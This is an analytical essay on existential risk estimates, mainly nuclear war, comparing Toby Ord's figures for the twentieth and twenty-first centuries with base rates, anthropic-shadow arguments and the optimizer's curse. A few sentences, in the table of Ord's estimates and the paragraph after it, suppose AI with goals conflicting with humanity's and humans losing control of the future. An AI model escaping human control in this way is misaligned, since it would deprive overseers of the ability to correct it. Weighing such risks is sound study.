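The survivors would also live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent. A nuclear winter would hit all of them in the same years, so the true figure would be higher, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Even so, billions of deaths would lead to extinction only under very pessimistic assumptions.

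### The case for a higher terminal share

Some researchers who have studied nuclear winter do not rule out extinction. Ord notes that Carl Sagan thought it possible. Toon writes that deaths could approach the world's population, and compares the effects to those of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and about 75 percent of known species. But he describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme. A death toll close to the whole population could also still leave tens of millions of people alive.

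Ord is mostly concerned about effects that nobody has discovered. The world had nuclear weapons for 38 years before anyone described nuclear winter, so there may be other dangers that we still don't know about. This is a good reason to add something for ignorance to a figure as low as Oman's, though it is harder to say how much. Grilo replies that unknown factors could also lower the risk, and that estimates of extreme risks usually fall as people study them. The history of the subject gives some support to both views. Scientists kept finding new mechanisms, but fallout and ozone loss each looked less likely to end humanity after closer study, and later work in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of nuclear winter.

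A war could also have been an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation. The estimates from Oman and Rodriguez don't cover this. Ord says some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 percent, while others put it at 10 percent. He finds the lower estimate hard to believe, because civilisation arose independently more than five times. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, answered that there has been only one industrial revolution, and mentioned the argument that survivors would lack the easily mined fossil fuels that powered it.

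An unrecoverable collapse would have to include places like New Zealand, and Ord finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could destroy civilisation everywhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that today's food, water, energy and trade systems are so tightly linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could make them fail one after another. That argument is weaker for 1962, when countries depended less on each other and a larger share of people grew their own food.

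### Multiplying the two factors

Ord estimates a one in 1,000 existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years, based on a 5 percent chance of war and a 2 percent chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe. This is lower than he expected before researching his book. He gives no breakdown for the twentieth century, so the table below is a reconstruction. Its last column uses his 10 to 50 percent chance of war for the Cuban Missile Crisis alone, which is also a reasonable range for the whole period from 1945 to 2000.

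| Terminal share | Chance of war needed for a total risk of 1 percent | Total risk if the chance of war was 10 to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, for comparison | 10 percent | 1 to 5 percent |
| 2 percent, Ord's figure for the coming century | 50 percent | 0.2 to 1 percent |
| 0.01 percent, Oman's higher figure, for extinction only | impossible | 0.001 to 0.005 percent |

If a full-scale nuclear war had a 2 percent chance of ending humanity, a total risk of one in a hundred would require a 50 percent chance of such a war. That is at the top of the 10 to 50 percent range, and probably a little too high, since the range includes some nuclear wars that would have stayed limited. The required chance of war would be lower if a full-scale war was more likely to end humanity during the Cold War than Ord thinks it will be in this century, which is possible because stockpiles were larger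 then. At 4 percent, for example, the chance of full-scale war would need to have been 25 percent. But none of the known mechanisms supports a figure as high as 10 percent for the chance that such a war would end humanity.

Grilo's estimate is far lower than any in the table. He puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. He combines a very low estimate based on the death tolls of past wars with a second estimate, which is the product of three probabilities: a 1.31 percent annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22 percent chance that the world then can't produce enough food, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage leads to extinction.

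The last number, one in a million, matters most. Grilo takes it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so it is roughly a species' chance of dying out in an ordinary year. Using it for a worldwide famine assumes that the famine is hardly more dangerous than an ordinary year. Grilo defends the number with Oman's guess and Rodriguez's arguments, but Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times higher, although it is for a more severe nuclear winter.

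The terminal share is the main source of disagreement about the total. Defensible estimates of the chance of nuclear war run from about 5 to 60 percent, a factor of 12, whereas Ord's terminal share of 2 percent is 200 to 2,000 times Oman's estimate of extinction. Ord and Oman may not disagree much about nuclear winter itself, since Ord also thinks it would be unlikely to kill everyone. Most of Ord's 2 percent has to come from unrecoverable collapse and from effects that nobody has discovered, and there is almost no evidence about how likely either is.

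## Can the twentieth century serve as a base rate for this one?

Forecasters who know little about a case often start from a base rate, the frequency or probability of the outcome in similar past cases. No century has ended in existential catastrophe, so the frequency is zero. Ord's estimate of one in a hundred for the twentieth century is therefore the nearest thing to a base rate for a century in which humanity could destroy itself. Someone who starts there needs a good reason to accept his figure of one in six for this century.

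### How much survival can prove

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent in each, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99^2000, or about one in 540 million, so natural risk must be much lower than 1 percent. Ord told 80,000 Hours that our survival so far suggests a risk below one in 2,000 per century. The risk could be somewhat higher, since a species facing a risk of one in 2,000 would survive that long only 37 percent of the time, and one facing a risk of one in 670 would still do so 5 percent of the time.

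This argument works only for dangers that haven't grown, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The record for human-made dangers is far too short to rule out a high risk. Even if the risk had been 50 percent a century since the Industrial Revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, humanity would have had an 18 percent chance of surviving until now. At the same rate, the chance of surviving the 81 years since the first atomic bomb would have been 57 percent.

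Ord concludes from this only that we lack the reassurance about human-made risks that we have about asteroids, not that these risks are high. He finds a little comfort in the longer record. Humans lived through ice ages, and whatever made them resilient then might help in a disaster of their own making. But if they survived mainly because large asteroids seldom hit the Earth, we can't infer from their survival how they would cope with a new kind of danger.

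One safe century is also too little evidence to distinguish between Ord's two figures, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely if the risk is 1 percent as it is if the risk is one in six. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should afterwards give the lower one a probability of 54 percent. It would take more than 17 safe centuries in a row to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

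Laplace's rule of succession leads to the same conclusion. It starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely, and after n safe centuries it puts the chance of disaster in the next one at 1/(n + 2). That chance is about one in 2,000 after 2,000 safe centuries but one in three after only one, and the second figure mostly reflects the starting assumption.

### The anthropic shadow

Our survival might also mislead us because nobody could have observed our extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses that term for the histories that leave no observers, and argues that this selection effect makes people underestimate the most destructive risks. The paper is mainly about natural hazards, but the same arithmetic applies to nuclear war.

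Let p be the chance of a full-scale nuclear war and c its terminal share. History can then go three ways: peace, with probability 1 − p; a war that humanity survives, with probability p(1 − c); or a terminal war, with probability pc. Only peace and a survivable war leave anyone to look back, so the chance that survivors find peace in their past is

P(peace, given survival) = (1 − p) / (1 − pc)

If war had a 50 percent chance of happening and a 2 percent chance of killing everyone if it did, survivors would find peace in their past 50.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the true chance. If war had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, survivors would find peace 91 percent of the time and might think that war had been unlikely. Ćirković and colleagues use the same numbers as in this second case for a supervolcano that has a 50 percent chance of erupting and leaves humanity a 10 percent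 chance of survival. Survivors would find an eruption in their past only one time in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency they would observe. If an eruption had only a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the true probability would be 1.01 times the observed frequency.

So the effect can't hide much of the danger of a war that humanity would nearly always survive. The effect is larger if we count people instead of histories, because even a survivable war would leave fewer people to look back. Suppose the odds of war were even and a war would have killed five of every eight people. If a person looking back is equally likely to be any of those who might have been alive, that person has a 73 percent chance of looking back on peace.

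Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record, however deadly the event. Survivors of a dangerous history will usually find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But a long period of survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

An example shows how. Suppose the record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption in each period is P, and the chance of surviving one is Q, the probability of this record is

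11 × P × (1 − P)^10 × Q

Q multiplies the result by the same amount whatever P is, so it cancels when we compare values of P. The record is about 72 times as likely if P is one in 11 as if P is one in two. The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that P is one in two and wants to predict what survivors will find. It isn't a reason for survivors who have found one eruption in 11 periods to multiply their estimate by 5.5.

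Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have been alive whatever happened here. Unlike a human, the Martian could have discovered that humanity had died out. But both are looking at the same record, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion from it. As for counting people, Thomas points out that we don't normally change our estimate of a coin's bias because more people would exist if it landed heads. Thomas expects this step to be controversial, since it depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence.

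The argument about P and Q seems right to the extent that we have a long record to count. We don't have one for nuclear war, and with a terminal share of 2 percent the correction is only about 1 percent anyway. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his book doesn't rely on this kind of reasoning, although some theories of it would cause problems for parts of the book.

### From one in a hundred to one in six

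Ord's general reason for expecting more risk this century is the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, an idea he credits to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Power has grown exponentially by many measures, while wisdom, in Ord's words, "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He sees no reason for the gap to narrow by itself, so he expects this century to be more dangerous than the last, and the next one more dangerous still.

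This argument supports an increase in risk but doesn't establish its size. A risk of two in a hundred would fit it as well as one in six. We can't get the size by extending the trend either. If the nineteenth century faced only natural risks of about one in 10,000, then the risk rose a hundredfold in the twentieth, to about one in 100, and another hundredfold rise would make catastrophe certain.

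Ord reaches his figure by estimating separate dangers. The table shows his main estimates for the next hundred years, which Aird lists and discusses in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. The last column adds any precedent from the twentieth century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Twentieth-century precedent |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | none |
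| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | state weapons programmes |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | nuclear weapons, unforeseen in 1900 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | totalitarian states |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 55 years of near misses |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | little |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | little |

These add up to about 19 percent, slightly more than one in six, as expected for rounded numbers that partly overlap. Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review of the book that AI accounts for about ten of the 17 percentage points and engineered pandemics for another three. Nuclear war made up nearly all of the twentieth-century risk but is now a tiny part of the total, and Ord's figure for it has fallen about tenfold. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add up to about 0.3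 percent, lower than his figure for the twentieth century.

Ord didn't extrapolate his one in six for this century from his one in a hundred for the twentieth. He gets his one in ten for AI by multiplying a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of the future. Someone who is now sure that people will build it, but keeps Ord's 20 percent, would say one in five. Neither of Ord's two percentages comes from the history of nuclear weapons, so he could learn that the Cold War had been ten times safer than he thought and still have the same reasons to worry about AI.

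The past is also a poor guide to engineered pandemics because genetic tools are spreading. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord*, Ord says that two radical new genetic techniques went from leading laboratories to undergraduate science competitions in less than two years. How a few governments behaved is weak evidence of what will happen when millions of people have these tools.

The twentieth century is more useful for the unforeseen dangers. Nobody knew in 1930 that a nuclear bomb was possible, so a forecaster in 1900 would have had to count it as an unforeseen danger. On Ord's figures, this one surprise carried a risk of nearly one in a hundred. His estimate for surprises in the next hundred years, one in 30, is about three times as high, which is roughly the margin of error he allows for each estimate. One in 30 seems a little high compared with a base rate from one century, but this is the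 right sort of comparison.

Ord's one-in-six estimate also includes some optimism. In 2018 he said he expected humanity to start taking these risks seriously, particularly later in the century. If he knew it wouldn't, he would put the risk at one in two or one in three. His figure for the twentieth century doesn't depend on a forecast like this, because we know what people did about nuclear weapons.

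### Which years to count

The base rate also depends on which years we count. Nearly all of Ord's one in a hundred belongs to the 55 nuclear years. If we put the entire risk in those years and assume that it continues at the same average rate for a hundred years, we get

1 − 0.99^(100/55) ≈ 1.8 percent

If all of the risk fell between 1945 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, the same calculation gives 2.2 percent. Counting only the years before 1945 gives about one in 10,000. The nuclear years are the better comparison for a century that has nuclear weapons throughout, but even the highest of these rates is less than a seventh of Ord's one in six.

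The base rate makes Ord's estimate for nuclear war look low. He gives one in 1,000 for the next hundred years, and the rate from the nuclear years is 18 times higher. The fall in stockpiles since 1986 and the direct line the superpowers set up after the Cuban crisis explain part of the difference. But his estimate also depends on his judgement that full-scale war has become much less likely, which later events have made harder to defend.

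Ord concludes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, that "nuclear risk is up". He had called war between great powers in the 2020s almost unthinkable in the book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought the nuclear powers much closer to fighting each other, though not as close as in 1962. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in 2026 and could not be renewed again. Ord thought stockpiles would most likely start to grow, "perhaps a long way". The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45 percent of the field's funding.

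Larger arsenals could raise both the chance of war and the chance that a war would end in existential catastrophe. Ord doesn't say how much the risk has risen. Even if it had doubled, to one in 500, it would be one-fiftieth of his estimate for AI, and the total risk would hardly change.

The update also lowers the estimated risk from climate change, because the worst emissions path now looks unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect. On AI, Ord finds it reassuring that language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but he worries that the world's largest companies are now racing to build more powerful systems.

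### Should forecasts start from the past?

The best argument for starting from the historical record is that people's sense of danger is often wrong. Robert Wiblin told Ord that his own picture of the world would lead him to expect disasters that kill millions to happen all the time. They happen much less often, so his picture must be missing something, perhaps the work people do to prevent them. Ord agreed. The same could be true of AI and biotechnology, where a disaster is easier to imagine than all the people who would try to stop it.

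But this method would have failed in 1900. A forecaster who relied on 2,000 centuries of survival would have put the risk for the coming century below one in 2,000. If Ord is right about the twentieth century, that estimate would have been at least 20 times too low, because the record contained nothing like a nuclear weapon. titotal raises a similar problem for AI in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

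Arguing about existential risk doesn't seem to bring people closer to agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters could earn money by writing arguments that persuaded others, but few people changed their minds. We would expect this if they disagreed about where to start, since little evidence is strong enough to overcome that difference.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but that there is no comparable group of past cases for AI. On this view, neither the twentieth century nor anything else provides a base rate for AI. The objection is strong against anyone who treats one in ten as a measurement, but weaker as a guide to policy, because a government that sets the number aside still has to decide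 how much to spend on the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late to act.

High estimates may also come from the way people choose which dangers to worry about. Suppose a researcher looks at ten threats that each have a true risk of one in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one estimate comes out at one in 100, and the researcher will think that threat is the worst. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it is strongest where the estimates are least certain. It therefore affects Ord's estimate for AI more than his estimate for nuclear war, and could make this century look more dangerous than the last one even if it isn't.

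The size of the correction depends on how much the threats really differ. If one of the ten were a hundred times more dangerous than the others, it would rank first or tie for first even with errors of this size, and its estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high. To work out the correction, we would need to know how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, which is the question we started with. The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that has little evidence behind it, but we can't use it to calculate a better one.

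Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds that high estimates of existential risk, even if true, tend to weaken the case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important in a range of models, although people often use them to support that case. In a simple model that helps explain this result, the risk is r in every century, so humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 99 if r is one in 100 and five if r is one in six. Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century to that expectation in both cases, so it's no more valuable when the risk is high.

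Ord expects the risk to change. He thinks the dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either fails or makes itself much safer, and that a safe humanity could have a very long future. If he is right, getting through this century is more valuable, but no century in this period is a reliable base rate for the next.

The risk in the twentieth century can still serve as a starting estimate for this one, to be revised in light of new evidence. Going from Ord's one in a hundred for the last century to his one in six for this one means raising the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 5, a factor of about 20. To justify that increase, the evidence about AI and biotechnology would have to be about 20 times as likely if this century were heading for catastrophe as if it were not. People who accept Ord's figure for the last century can disagree about his figure for this one, depending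 on whether they think the evidence is that strong.
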